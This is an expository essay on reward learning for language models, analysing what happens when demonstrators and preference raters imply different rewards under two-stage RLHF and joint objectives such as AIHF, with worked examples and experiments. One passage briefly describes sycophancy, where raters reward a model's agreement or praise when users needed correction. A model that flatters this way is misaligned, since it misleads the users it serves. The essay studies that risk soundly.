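# When demonstrators and preference raters imply conflicting rewards

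## Two kinds of human evidence and the assumption of one reward

Developers train large language models partly on evidence from people, usually in two forms. A demonstration is an answer that a person writes for the model to imitate. A comparison is a person's judgment that one of two answers to the same prompt is better. Researchers treat both as evidence of a reward, a number that expresses how good an answer is, and training pushes the model toward answers with a high reward. But the demonstrators who write answers and the raters who compare them may favor different answers, in which case the two sets of data imply different rewards.

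Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, trace the idea of recovering an objective from behavior to Kalman's 1964 work on control theory and to inverse reinforcement learning, which Ng and Russell brought into AI in 2000. In inverse reinforcement learning, an observer watches an expert act and asks which reward the actions would maximize. Learning from comparisons came later and was modeled on how economists study preferences. Language-model developers adopted both methods for separate stages of training. Wiliński, Leqi and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, write that demonstrations now guide a stage of imitation, while preference judgments and automatic verifiers supply the reward for reinforcement learning. Demonstrations no longer have to come from people. *On Distinguishing Capability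 Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) points out that the same imitation objective works on human answers, the output of a search procedure, or samples that passed a reward filter.

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) reproduces a Reddit post in which a twenty-year-old asks for tips before his first real date, a bicycle trip to the beach. His own summary, which serves as the demonstration, says in 21 words that he is going to the beach, is "terrified", and wants to know what to bring and what to do. A model that the researchers had trained on human comparisons wrote 28 words, adding that the date is tomorrow and that the trip is by bicycle. The paper reports no judgment of this pair, but suppose that a rater sees both summaries and picks the longer one. The writer's choice seems to show that a terse line was the best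 of everything he could have typed, while the rater's seems to show that the added detail was worth seven more words. The rater compared two summaries, but the writer produced his without seeing any of the countless alternatives.

### The two-stage pipeline

Developers usually use both kinds of evidence in two stages. They first train a model to imitate demonstrations, then optimize it for a reward learned from comparisons alone. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the version behind InstructGPT, which OpenAI built from its earlier model GPT-3.

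In the first stage, supervised fine-tuning, the researchers trained GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts with answers written by contractors. A language model gives a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the probability of a whole answer y to a prompt x is the product of its tokens' probabilities. This is usually written π(y | x), where π is the policy, the model seen as a probability distribution over answers. Supervised fine-tuning adjusts the model's parameters to make the contractors' demonstrations as probable as possible, without using a reward.

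The second stage begins with reward modeling. Raters ranked between four and nine model outputs per prompt, for about 33,000 prompts; nine outputs give 36 pairs. The researchers then trained a reward model r, a network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, by minimizing the average of

−log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

where y_w is the answer that the rater preferred, y_l is the other one, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability. Only the difference between the two scores matters, so adding a constant to every reward changes nothing. Ouyang and colleagues used that freedom to shift the scale until the demonstrations scored zero on average. Apart from the weights with which the reward model started, this shift was all that the demonstrations contributed to the reward.

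Reinforcement learning comes last. The model produces answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm called PPO (proximal policy optimization) adjusts the policy to raise the average of

r(x, y) − λ · log(π(y | x) / π_SFT(y | x))

where π_SFT is the model after supervised fine-tuning. Averaged over the policy's own answers, the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the policy has moved from π_SFT, and λ sets the price of moving. Papers usually write β for λ. Stiennon and colleagues give this penalty two purposes: it deters the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer, and it keeps the answers close to the sort that the reward model saw during its own training.

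The demonstrations therefore still constrain the policy in the last step. Li, Zeng and colleagues (2024) show in *Learning Reward and Policy Jointly from Demonstration and Preference Improves Alignment* that, when the set of answers is finite, the best policy under the penalized objective gives each answer a probability proportional to π_SFT(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/λ). The first factor comes from imitation and the second from ratings, and the procedure doesn't check whether they favor the same answers.

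Demonstrations and preference ratings can favor different models even before reinforcement learning starts. Ouyang and colleagues found that the model's fit to held-out demonstrations began to worsen after one pass through the demonstrations, yet further passes kept raising both the reward model's score and people's ratings. They trained for sixteen passes and chose the final fine-tuned model by its reward score, so the raters' preferences helped decide which fine-tuned model to keep. Overconfidence on the training answers could explain the worsening fit without any disagreement between writers and raters.

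### Reading a reward back from choices

To say that a writer and a rater imply different rewards, one needs a rule that links behavior to reward in each case. For demonstrations the common rule is the softmax, or Boltzmann, choice model:

P(y | x) = exp(R(x, y)/β) / Σ exp(R(x, y′)/β)

R(x, y) is the reward of answer y to prompt x, and the sum runs over every answer y′ that the writer could have given. The temperature β, a positive number, measures noise. When β is close to zero the writer almost always produces the best answer, and when it is very large all answers become about equally likely. For comparisons the rule is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952:

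P(a preferred to b | x) = σ(R(x, a) − R(x, b))

A rater is equally likely to pick either of two answers with equal reward. If the rewards differ by 1, the rater picks the higher-reward answer about 73% of the time, and if they differ by 2, about 88% of the time.

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, show that these are one rule with two different menus. The demonstrator chooses from an implicit set, all the answers a person might have written, and the rater from an explicit pair. If β is 1 and the softmax has only two options, it becomes the Bradley–Terry formula. Jeon and colleagues add a warning about the implicit menu: since nobody observes it, the analyst may get it wrong and infer a worse reward. (They and Ghosal and colleagues multiply the reward by a "rationality" coefficient instead of dividing it by a temperature, so a high value in their papers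 corresponds to a low β here.)

Both rules also run backwards. Dividing the softmax probabilities of two answers cancels the sum, and what remains is

R(x, a) − R(x, b) = β · log(n_a / n_b)

where n_a and n_b count how many demonstrators wrote each answer. When raters compare just these two answers, the corresponding formula is

R(x, a) − R(x, b) = log(w_a / w_b)

where w_a and w_b count how many preferred each. The result is the group's implied reward, the reward under which its observed writing or judging would be most probable. It fixes differences only, so one answer needs an arbitrary reference value.

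Suppose that 80 of 100 writers summarize the beach post with the short version and 20 with the long one, while 70 of 100 raters prefer the long one. The writers' choices imply that the short version is better by β · log 4, or about 1.39β. The raters' choices imply that the long version is better by log(70/30), or about 0.85. With these same choices, the pipeline's result depends on λ, which sets the penalty for moving away from the writers' distribution. At λ = 1 the model produces the short summary 63% of the time, and at λ = 0.1 it produces the long one 99.9% of the time.

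Real writers hardly ever produce the same text twice, so we can't count whole answers in this way and have to use the fine-tuned model's probabilities instead. The implied reward then depends on the baseline. Each extra token multiplies an answer's probability by a number below one, so a reward read directly from log π_SFT penalizes long answers for their length. A common alternative measures the change from the model before fine-tuning, π_0, and takes β · log(π_SFT(y | x) / π_0(y | x)) as the implied reward. The two methods can give different rewards for the same writers.

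In *Lecture 8* of his course on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), Lambert calls inverse reinforcement learning "oddly absent from RLHF practice". Research groups have nonetheless used it to extract explicit rewards from demonstrations. Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, learn a reward model from demonstrations without any preference data. Wiliński and colleagues train a small classifier to tell demonstrations from the model's own samples using a few features of the response, and derive a reward from the classifier. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025), a survey, contrasts such methods with preference labels, which are noisy, ambiguous and costly. Researchers can therefore estimate and optimize the demonstrators' implied reward, at least in experiments.

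### One reward behind the writing and the judging

The two formulas do not require R to be the same reward in both. Jeon and colleagues explicitly assume that it is. If the observations are independent given the reward, the probability of a mixed data set is the product of one factor for each demonstration or comparison. Every factor contains the same reward, and only the noise coefficient may differ between factors. A joint objective, which fits one reward to both kinds of data at once, relies on this assumption.

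How plausible it is to assume one reward depends on who wrote the demonstrations and who judged the outputs. In 2022, OpenAI used one team of about 40 contractors for both kinds of data, after giving them a screening test and detailed instructions. In the earlier summarization work, Reddit users had written the summaries for other Reddit users. Hired labelers later judged those summaries by how faithfully they conveyed the post to someone who could not read it, a standard no one had asked the Reddit users to meet.

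Experiments can also assume a single reward. *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (2025) generates demonstrations by training artificial agents on a known reward function, or on its negation for examples of bad behavior. It then ranks the demonstrations automatically by the same known function. Such a test can show that a method combines two consistent sources well, but not how it handles inconsistent ones.

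Lambert has a more basic doubt, which applies even to raters alone. A reward model compresses helpfulness, honesty, tone, format, length and taste into one number, although people's preferences shift with context and framing and can even be cyclic, so that someone prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. If he is right, a single R is already an approximation of the raters' preferences, even before we consider the writers' demonstrations.

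### What counts as conflict

Two data sets conflict when no single reward explains both, even after allowing for chance and for different noise in each. In the beach example, the writers' gap and the raters' gap have opposite signs, and because β is positive, no value of it can turn one into the other. With three or more answers, the groups can conflict even if they rank the answers in the same order. Suppose writers produce a, b and c in the ratio 4 : 2 : 1, so the steps from c to b and from b to a are equal. If raters prefer b to c 90% of the time but a to b only 60% of the time, their steps are about 2.2 and 0.4, and no β fits both. This milder kind of mismatch may also mean that the choice model is wrong (misspecification), so a finding of conflict always depends on the assumed link between reward and behavior.

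Small samples can make demonstrations and preferences seem to conflict when they don't. Li and colleagues give an example in which two answers are equally good, the demonstrations split 50 to 50, and ten comparisons split 6 to 4. The comparisons seem to favor one answer, but a fair coin gives six or more heads in ten tosses about 38% of the time. More data helps distinguish chance disagreements from real ones, because the standard error of an evenly split preference rate falls from 16 percentage points with ten independent comparisons to 1.6 with a thousand. Ratings of actual text are noisy enough for this to matter. Ouyang and colleagues report that their training labelers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time.

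A difference in noise is harder to rule out. Lambert stresses that judging an answer is easier than writing one, so writers may well be the noisier group. But softmax noise only brings the frequencies of two options closer together, without reversing which is more common. If the writers shared the reward of the raters who chose the long summary 70% of the time, but wrote at temperature β = 4, they would produce the long summary about 55% of the time. They would produce it at least half the time at any temperature.

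Ghosal and colleagues studied what happens when an analyst assumes the wrong noise level. In simulated grid worlds, they first collected feedback on rewards they already knew, estimated the noise from it, and then inferred a reward the learner did not know. For very noisy feedback, this worked much better than a fixed default and about as well as knowing the true noise level. Overestimating people's reliability did far more damage than underestimating it, because after a mistaken choice the likelihood of the true reward falls exponentially as the assumed reliability rises. An analyst who reads careless demonstrations as careful ones can thus find a conflict that is not there. An analyst can also miss a real conflict. A model with a free β fits the 80–20 and 70–30 splits above best by treating one group's choices as coin flips, which attributes the conflict to noise. Calibrating on a known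 reward guards against this because it sets the noise level before the disputed data come in.

Finally, demonstrations and comparisons may cover different answers. In another example from Li and colleagues, the comparisons cover all fifty possible answers, but the demonstrations leave out the last few. Taken literally, this implies a reward of minus infinity for the missing answers, even though the writers never rejected them and raters might give them ordinary scores. Such gaps are normal with language models. The InstructGPT raters ranked model outputs, so their data had few answers in common with the demonstrations. Stiennon and colleagues included the original human summaries in some of their comparisons, which allows a more direct check for conflict.

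Raters seldom judge the same answers that demonstrators write, so the evidence for conflict comes mostly from properties that many answers share. Length is the easiest to measure. Raters may choose longer answers than demonstrators write, which is a length bias when the content doesn't warrant the extra length. Agreement with the user takes more judgment to measure because agreeing is often correct. The problem, which researchers call sycophancy, arises when raters reward agreement or praise where the user needed correction. Raters also sometimes prefer the model's text to the human's, in which case the second stage of the pipeline gives low scores to the answers that the first stage taught the model to imitate.

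## What a joint objective does with conflicting data

A joint objective learns the reward from both demonstrations and comparisons, whereas the two-stage pipeline learns it almost entirely from comparisons. One fully worked-out version for language models is Alignment with Integrated Human Feedback (AIHF), which Li and colleagues posted in 2024 and published at ICLR 2025 as *Joint Reward and Policy Learning with Demonstrations and Human Feedback Improves Alignment*. They wanted to use data more efficiently, because a reward model trained only on comparisons ignores what demonstrations reveal about people's preferences and may be inaccurate when comparisons are scarce. They did not design AIHF to handle disagreement between the two sources, but its objective does affect what the model learns when they disagree.

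AIHF looks for the reward parameters θ that maximize

w_1 · L_1(π_θ) + L_2(R_θ)

L_1 is the average log-probability of the demonstrations under the policy π_θ, and L_2 is the average log-probability of the raters' judgments under the Bradley–Terry model with reward R_θ. The demonstrations have weight w_1 ≥ 0. The policy has no parameters of its own. For each candidate reward, π_θ must be the policy that maximizes average reward minus a KL penalty for moving away from an initial policy π_0. Li and colleagues use the same β as the coefficient of that penalty and as the temperature of the softmax choice model.

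Optimization researchers call this a bilevel problem because every candidate reward in the outer problem needs its own solution to the inner one. If w_1 is zero, the two levels can be solved one after the other, as ordinary reward modeling followed by reinforcement learning.

### The gradient and the algorithm

To improve the reward step by step, one needs the gradient of the objective, the direction in which a small change to θ raises it fastest. L_2 depends on the reward directly, so its gradient is simple. L_1 depends on the reward only through the best policy, which has the form

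π_θ(y | x) = π_0(y | x) · exp(R_θ(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) adds up the numerator over every possible answer. The logarithm of this expression has three parts. The first, log π_0, doesn't change with θ. The second is R_θ/β. The third is −log Z, and the derivative of log Z turns out to be the average of ∇R_θ/β over the policy's own answers. Therefore

∇L_1 = (1/β) · E[∇R_θ(x, y_demo) − ∇R_θ(x, y_own)]

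where y_demo is a demonstration and y_own is an answer that the policy generates. Following this gradient raises the reward of demonstrations and lowers the reward of the policy's own samples. The pressure stops when the policy's answers match the demonstrations on average, because the two terms then cancel.

The formula also uses samples from the policy to avoid summing over every text a person might have written, which is infeasible. (*Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* avoids the same sum by treating feedback as a set of orderings.) The drawback of using the policy's answers this way is that the gradient lowers their reward without any evidence that they are worse than the demonstrations, which matters when raters prefer the model's text.

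Algorithm 1 in the paper alternates between the two levels. In each round, reinforcement learning first improves the policy for the current reward. The algorithm then draws a demonstration, an answer from the updated policy, and a pair that a rater has judged, and computes

g = w_1 · [∇R(y_demo) − ∇R(y_own)] + [1 − σ(R(y_w) − R(y_l))] · [∇R(y_w) − ∇R(y_l)]

where y_w is again the preferred answer. Finally it moves θ a small step along g. The factor 1/β has disappeared from the first term, and a developer can absorb it into w_1. The factor in front of the second term is close to zero for pairs that the reward already ranks correctly by a wide margin, so comparisons push hardest where the reward gets them wrong. The policy doesn't have to reach its optimum in every round. Under standard smoothness assumptions, Li and colleagues prove that the average squared gradient shrinks in proportion to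 1/√K over K rounds.

Two variants of AIHF need less computation and no separate reward model. They build on direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on comparisons by treating β · log(π(y | x)/π_0(y | x)) as the reward of an answer. Direct AIHF adds w_1 times the log-probability of the demonstrations to DPO's objective. Self-Play AIHF instead adds a DPO-style comparison in which the demonstration is always preferred to the policy's own answer. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), several of whom worked on AIHF, equate these variants with methods that other groups had proposed under different names in their tutorial *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*. They also warn that DPO drops the requirement that the policy be optimal for some reward. In a small example they take from earlier work, a policy can minimize DPO's loss while giving most of its probability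 to an answer that no rater saw and that the initial policy never produces. The demonstration term in Direct AIHF discourages this, since giving probability to other answers leaves less for the demonstrations.

### Adding rewards or pooling observations

To compare the joint objective with the two-stage pipeline, Li and colleagues analyze a simplified case with a finite set of answers and no initial preference among them. Supervised fine-tuning then reproduces the frequencies in the demonstrations, so π_SFT(y) is proportional to exp(R_D(y)/β), where R_D is the demonstrators' implied reward. The penalized reinforcement learning step multiplies this by exp(R_P(y)/β), where R_P is the raters' implied reward. Multiplying exponentials adds their exponents:

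π_two-stage(y) ∝ exp((R_D(y) + R_P(y))/β)

The two-stage policy is the softmax of the sum of the two implied rewards. The number of demonstrations and comparisons affects how precisely each reward is estimated, but not its weight in the sum.

The joint objective pools the observations instead. With two answers, let p be the policy's probability of giving the long one. At β = 1, p is also the share of raters whom the model expects to prefer the long answer. Suppose that k_D of n_D demonstrators wrote the long answer and k_P of n_P raters preferred it. When each observation has equal weight, the joint log-likelihood is

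(k_D + k_P) · log p + (n_D + n_P − k_D − k_P) · log(1 − p)

which is highest at

p = (k_D + k_P) / (n_D + n_P)

This is the average of the writers' share and the raters' share, weighted by the number of observations from each group.

In the beach summary example, demonstrators write the long version 20% of the time and raters prefer it 70% of the time. The two-stage pipeline multiplies the shares, which gives 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14 for the long version and 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 for the short one. It therefore produces the long version 0.14/(0.14 + 0.24), or 37%, of the time, regardless of the number of demonstrations and comparisons. The joint result depends on those numbers, and with 100 of each it is (20 + 70)/200, or 45%.

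| Demonstrations | Comparisons | Two-stage | Joint, uniform π_0 | Joint, π_0 fine-tuned on the demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 37% | 45% | 29% |
| 100 | 900 | 37% | 65% | 35% |
| 900 | 100 | 37% | 25% | 22% |

The writers and raters hold the same views in every row. Only the amount of data from each group changes, and with a uniform π_0 that is enough to decide which summary the model usually gives. Data volume therefore settles a disagreement about values. Volume depends on cost, and Zeng and colleagues note in their tutorial that demonstrations are typically more expensive to collect than preferences. InstructGPT's developers had about fifteen ranked pairs for every demonstration. If a joint objective weighted each pair the same as a demonstration, the raters' data would make up about 94% of the total weight.

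Collecting more data doesn't bring the joint estimate closer to either group's value. With 100 observations from each group, the joint estimate of 45% has a standard error of about 3 percentage points. With 10,000 from each, the standard error falls to 0.3 points, but the estimate is still centered on 45%, which neither group holds. Li and colleagues count low variance as an advantage of the joint policy, and it is one when both groups share a reward. In their example, 100 demonstrations are split evenly and ten comparisons are split 6 to 4. The true value is 50%, the joint policy gives 51%, and the two-stage policy gives 60%. But if the ten raters' preferences really did differ from those of the hundred writers, the joint objective would remove most of that difference as if it were sampling error.

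The equal weighting is itself a choice. Algorithm 1 draws one demonstration and one comparison per round, so the counts drop out unless w_1 reflects them. For a fixed w_1 the beach example gives

p = (0.2 · w_1 + 0.7) / (w_1 + 1)

Li and colleagues describe w_1 as reflecting the relative size of the two data sets, which again weights them by volume. A developer could set w_1 some other way, but the objective doesn't determine whose view deserves more weight.

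Training on a joint objective also produces no warning of the conflict. At w_1 = 1 and p = 0.45, the demonstrations contribute a gradient of 0.2 − 0.45 = −0.25, which pushes the long summary's reward advantage down, and the comparisons contribute 0.7 − 0.45 = +0.25, which pushes it up. The total gradient is zero and training has converged, although the reward fits neither data set well. A developer would have to log the two gradients separately to notice that they cancel.

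In practice, π_0 is usually a model already trained to imitate demonstrations, which the simplified analysis leaves out. If the joint objective reuses those demonstrations, they count twice, once in π_0 and once in L_1. The table's last column shows this case. With 100 observations from each group, the long summary's probability falls to 29%, lower than in the two-stage pipeline. At β = 1, no number of additional comparisons could raise it above 37%.

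The two methods also differ when the groups agree. If 70% of writers and 70% of raters favor the long summary, the joint policy (with a uniform π_0) produces it 70% of the time. The two-stage policy produces it 84% of the time because it adds the two rewards, which counts the shared preference twice.

With three or more answers, the joint policy is no longer a simple average, and it can favor an answer that neither source alone would favor. Li and colleagues write the policy as an average with weights that depend on the policy itself, but the algebra is exact only when there are two answers or the sources agree. Suppose that of 100 writers, 10 produce answer a, 80 produce b and 10 produce c. Raters prefer a to b in 1,000 of 1,100 comparisons, and c to a in 9 of 10. A policy fitted to either source alone gives answer a a probability of about 10%. A policy fitted to both gives it about 70%,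 because the low share of c comes mostly from the writers and the choice between a and b comes mostly from the raters.

### Testing for conflict before pooling

A likelihood-ratio test can show whether pooling is reasonable. It compares the log-likelihood of a fit with one shared reward to that of a fit with a separate reward for each group. With 100 demonstrations and 100 comparisons in the beach example, the shared reward predicts 45% for both groups and has a log-likelihood of −137.6. Separate rewards predict 20% and 70% and have a log-likelihood of −111.1. The test statistic is twice the difference, or about 53. Separate rewards need one more parameter than a shared one, so the test has one degree of freedom, and chance alone would push the statistic above 3.84 only 5% of the time. Even with ten observations per group and the same shares, the statistic would be 5.3, and chance alone would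 produce a value at least that large roughly one time in fifty.

This version assumes equal noise in both groups. Separate noise coefficients improve the shared fit but cannot reverse which summary a group favors. The best shared fit keeps the writers' 20% and treats the raters as choosing at random. That lowers the statistic from 53 to about 16, which is still far too high to be due to chance.

The result also depends on how much data each group provides. With more than about 2.3 comparisons per demonstration, the shared reward fits better if it keeps the raters' 70% and treats the writers as choosing at random. Estimating noise from the disputed data in a joint objective will therefore tend to make the group with less data look unreliable.

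For real text, a developer could train one reward model on both sources and one on each source alone, then compare how well they predict held-out demonstrations and comparisons. The 3.84 threshold would not apply to networks with billions of parameters, but resampling the prompts would give a rough estimate of the uncertainty. The joint model could still fit poorly because of misspecification, for instance if writers keep their answers short to save effort and the choice model doesn't account for this.

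Some theoretical work treats feedback as hard constraints instead of probabilities. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) assumes a reward that is a weighted sum of features. A demonstration requires the demonstrated behavior to score at least as high as any alternative from the same starting point, while a comparison can order any two behaviors. The paper proves that comparisons narrow down the possible rewards strictly more than demonstrations do, but the proof assumes that both kinds of feedback come from a single true reward. If the writers' majority choice requires the short summary to score at least as high as the long one, and the raters' majority choice requires the reverse, the only rewards left score the two equally, as if both groups were indifferent.

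*Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (2026) lets each source of comparisons have its own distorted reward, and gives differing tastes for verbosity as an example. Its central assumption is that each source's deviations from an ideal rater, summed over training, stay within a limit. This suits occasional errors better than a lasting difference in taste. If the ideal rater chose the long summary 20% of the time and an actual source chose it 70%, each comparison would add 0.5 to the total, and the source would reach a limit of 50 after 100 comparisons.

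### What the AIHF experiments measured

Li and colleagues first tested AIHF on Pythia language models with 160 million, 1 billion and 2.8 billion parameters, using data from Anthropic-HH, a collection of human judgments of which of two model responses is more helpful or harmless. A separate reward model, also learned from preferences, scored the results. On the 1-billion-parameter model with 10,000 demonstrations and 5,000 comparisons, AIHF scored 1.167 and the two-stage pipeline scored 0.710. With 10,000 comparisons, the scores were 1.190 and 0.896. The gap was larger with fewer comparisons, which fits their claim that joint training helps most when the amounts of the two kinds of data are unbalanced. AIHF also moved the policy less far from its starting point than the two-stage pipeline did.

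A second set of experiments used a version of Mistral-7B, a model with about 7 billion parameters, that had already been through supervised fine-tuning. The training data were about 208,000 demonstrations from the UltraChat data set and 61,000 comparisons from the UltraFeedback data set. The researchers didn't have the hardware to run full reinforcement learning with PPO, so they had the policy generate several answers to each prompt, scored them with the learned reward, and applied DPO to the best and the worst. They tested the models on six benchmarks of reasoning, knowledge, truthfulness and mathematics.

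| Method | Pythia-1B score, 5,000 comparisons | Pythia-1B score, 10,000 comparisons | 7B benchmark average |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.463 | 0.474 | 63.19% |
| IPO, a relative of DPO | 0.616 | 0.650 | 62.08% |
| SPIN, self-play on demonstrations only | 0.625 | 0.625 | 60.35% |
| Two-stage pipeline (at 7B, the public model Zephyr-7B-beta) | 0.710 | 0.896 | 61.68% |
| Direct AIHF | 0.752 | 0.798 | 64.29% |
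| Self-Play AIHF | 0.640 | 0.674 | 64.50% |
| AIHF | 1.167 | 1.190 | 64.75% |

The 7B starting model averaged 59.46%. AIHF's lead over DPO is 1.56 percentage points, and more than half of it comes from the TruthfulQA benchmark, which measures whether a model repeats common falsehoods. Both AIHF variants scored below the two-stage pipeline on the small model with 10,000 comparisons.

Li and colleagues also tested the learned rewards on RewardBench, which measures how often a reward model gives the higher score to the preferred of two responses. Average accuracy rose from 71.15% with comparisons alone to 72.63% with both sources. Nearly all of the gain came from reasoning, where accuracy rose from 69.22% to 76.75%. Accuracy fell from 95.11% to 94.41% on ordinary chat and from 56.58% to 55.37% on difficult chat. The demonstrations evidently changed the reward, but RewardBench's pairs come from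 neither training set, so we can't tell from these mixed results whether the two sources conflicted.

Changing the weight on the demonstrations had a modest effect. Direct AIHF averaged 63.46% with w_1 = 0.01, 63.80% with 0.001, and 64.28% with 0.0001. Li and colleagues conclude that the improvement over the baseline is robust to this choice. The smallest weight gave the best average, but DPO, which gives demonstrations no weight, did worse than all three. In the two-answer formula, weights this small would give the demonstrations almost no influence, and even w_1 = 0.01 gives 69.5% long summaries. Demonstrations matter more with real text because the log-probability of a demonstration is a sum over all its tokens, often hundreds, whereas each comparison contributes a single term.

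### Whether the sources in these experiments disagreed

The Pythia experiments had no independent demonstrators. The 10,000 "demonstrations" were model responses that Anthropic's raters had chosen over an alternative, so they were skewed toward the raters' taste. For example, if half of a model's responses are long, and raters prefer the long response in 70% of pairs with one long and one short, then 60% of the chosen responses will be long. Any bias in the ratings therefore enters the joint objective through both the demonstration term and the preference term. The final score also came from a preference-based reward model, so the experiments did not measure whether the policy stayed close to what independent writers would have produced.

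In the 7B experiments, language models were both the demonstrators and the preference raters. The tutorial by Zeng and colleagues describes UltraChat as dialogues generated through "Turbo APIs", and UltraFeedback as 64,000 prompts with four model completions each, which GPT-4 judged for qualities such as helpfulness and honesty. The two datasets may well reflect different preferences, but these would be the preferences of AI systems, and the published results don't compare them. The starting model had also been fine-tuned on UltraChat already, which is the double counting in the last column of the first table.

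In two further experiments in the AIHF paper, the demonstrations and comparisons reflected the same reward by design. For simulated robots, Li and colleagues trained an expert on the environment's true reward and saved copies of it during training. The best copies produced the demonstrations, and weaker copies produced the behavior used in the comparisons. In the hopping task, the demonstrations averaged a return of about 3,560, against 3,025 for the preferred behavior in the comparisons and 2,345 for the rejected behavior. The experiment on positive movie reviews followed the same plan, with a sentiment classifier as the true reward. AIHF did well in both experiments, which supports the claim that joint training can combine good demonstrations with comparisons of mediocre behavior when both reflect the same reward.

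The simulation with fifty possible answers has a similar limit. Li and colleagues use it to show that the joint policy recovers answers that the demonstrations leave out, while the two-stage policy doesn't. They drew 2,000 demonstrations and 245,000 comparisons, 200 for each of the 1,225 pairs of answers. With more than a hundred comparisons per demonstration, the joint policy follows the raters almost completely, and the simulation was set up so that the raters were right.

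No joint-learning experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have used demonstrators and raters who are known to disagree. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) covers six kinds of feedback, including demonstrations and comparisons, but selects its demonstrations using the environment's own reward. *Meet Dynamic Individual Preferences* (2026) trains on opposing values, but both sides' values are expressed through demonstrations, and the model receives the relevant value as part of its input. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) considers a judge who compares the demonstrations of two drivers and may want something different from either. The judge's reward is the target by definition, so the theory need not reconcile it with the drivers' rewards.

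*Understanding Forgetting in LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning and Preference Learning* (2024) compares training on demonstrations and preference data in sequence with training on both together. Sequential training favored whichever objective came last. The paper proposes ALRIGHT, which alternates between the objectives and provably reaches any trade-off the developer selects. This method doesn't assume that one reward explains both kinds of data, but the developer still has to choose the trade-off. A trade-off between the two losses can also arise from forgetting alone, even if demonstrators and raters want the same answers.

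Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Uniform Forgetting*, trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO on one set of preferences after another, in four settings that ranged from conflicting to compatible objectives. Later training sometimes eroded the earlier preferences, sometimes left them stable and sometimes strengthened them, depending on how the objectives were related, how strong their signals were and which came first. All of the data were comparisons, but the same design with human demonstrations as one of the sources would test the static result directly. One could keep the writers and raters fixed, vary only how much data each group supplies, and set w_1 to match. If the result carries over to language models, the length of the answers should shift with the ratio of demonstrations to comparisons, even though both groups' preferences stay the same.

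## Why writers and raters diverge: populations, incentives and standards

How a developer should respond to a conflict depends on its cause. Giving raters more time and better pay might close a gap caused by hurried rating, but it won't help if writers and raters have different tastes. The cause is hard to identify because writers and raters often differ in several ways at once. They may be different people with different pay and instructions, and writing an answer is a different task from judging one.

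### Different people

People with different training can disagree about the same text. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) hired 28 writers from leading American Master of Fine Arts (MFA) programs in creative writing to imitate 50 well-known authors in excerpts of up to 450 words. For each author, the writers received 20 sample passages, a description of the style and a summary of what the excerpt should contain. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which newer models have since replaced, worked from the same prompt. This produced 150 pairs of one human and one AI excerpt.

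The MFA writers then judged the pairs, though never their own work. So did 516 college graduates without specialized literary training, recruited through the online platform Prolific. None of the judges knew which excerpt a person had written. They chose the better-written excerpt in each pair and, with the author's original passage for comparison, the one closer to the author's style. In a second condition, the researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on the complete works of each of 30 living authors, excluding the passages to be imitated, and compared these copies' excerpts with the same human ones.

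Each result is an odds ratio, the odds that a reader picks the AI excerpt divided by the odds that a reader picks the human one. If readers pick the AI excerpt a share p of the time, the ratio is (p/(1 − p))². Squaring makes preferences look more extreme than they are. For example, an odds ratio of 0.13 means that readers chose the AI excerpt about 27% of the time.

| Readers | Question | Prompted AI: odds ratio (share choosing AI) | Fine-tuned AI: odds ratio (share choosing AI) |
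|---|---|---|---|
| MFA-trained | Style | 0.16 (29%) | 8.16 (74%) |
| MFA-trained | Quality | 0.13 (27%) | 1.87 (58%) |
| General | Style | 1.06 (51%) | 16.65 (80%) |
| General | Quality | 1.82 (57%) | 5.42 (70%) |

When the models had only a prompt, the two groups disagreed about which excerpts were better written, even though they judged the same pairs and answered the same question. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the MFA readers' choices imply that the AI excerpts were worse by about 1.02 on average, and the general readers' choices imply that they were better by about 0.30. A developer who took demonstrations from the MFA writers and comparisons from the general readers would start with a conflict between the two.

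The general readers hardly agreed with one another. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.08 among them on the quality of the prompted excerpts and 0.41 among the MFA readers. Random choices alone don't explain the general readers' preference for AI text, because the 95% confidence interval for their odds ratio was 1.53 to 2.15, and a ratio of 1 would mean no preference. But their implied reward averages very different tastes, so it predicts any one reader's choice poorly.

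To find out what the MFA readers disliked, Chakrabarty and colleagues also scored every excerpt with Pangram, which detects AI-generated text. MFA readers were much less likely to choose prompted excerpts that Pangram rated as machine-written, while general readers did not penalize them. The density of clichés accounted for 16.4% of this effect among the MFA readers. Pangram flagged 97% of the prompted excerpts and 3% of the fine-tuned ones, for which the penalty mostly disappeared.

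The groups differed in pay as well as training. The MFA readers earned $7.50 for each judgment of quality and $10 for each judgment of style, while the general readers earned about $15 an hour. Some of the gap in their judgments could therefore reflect how carefully each group read.

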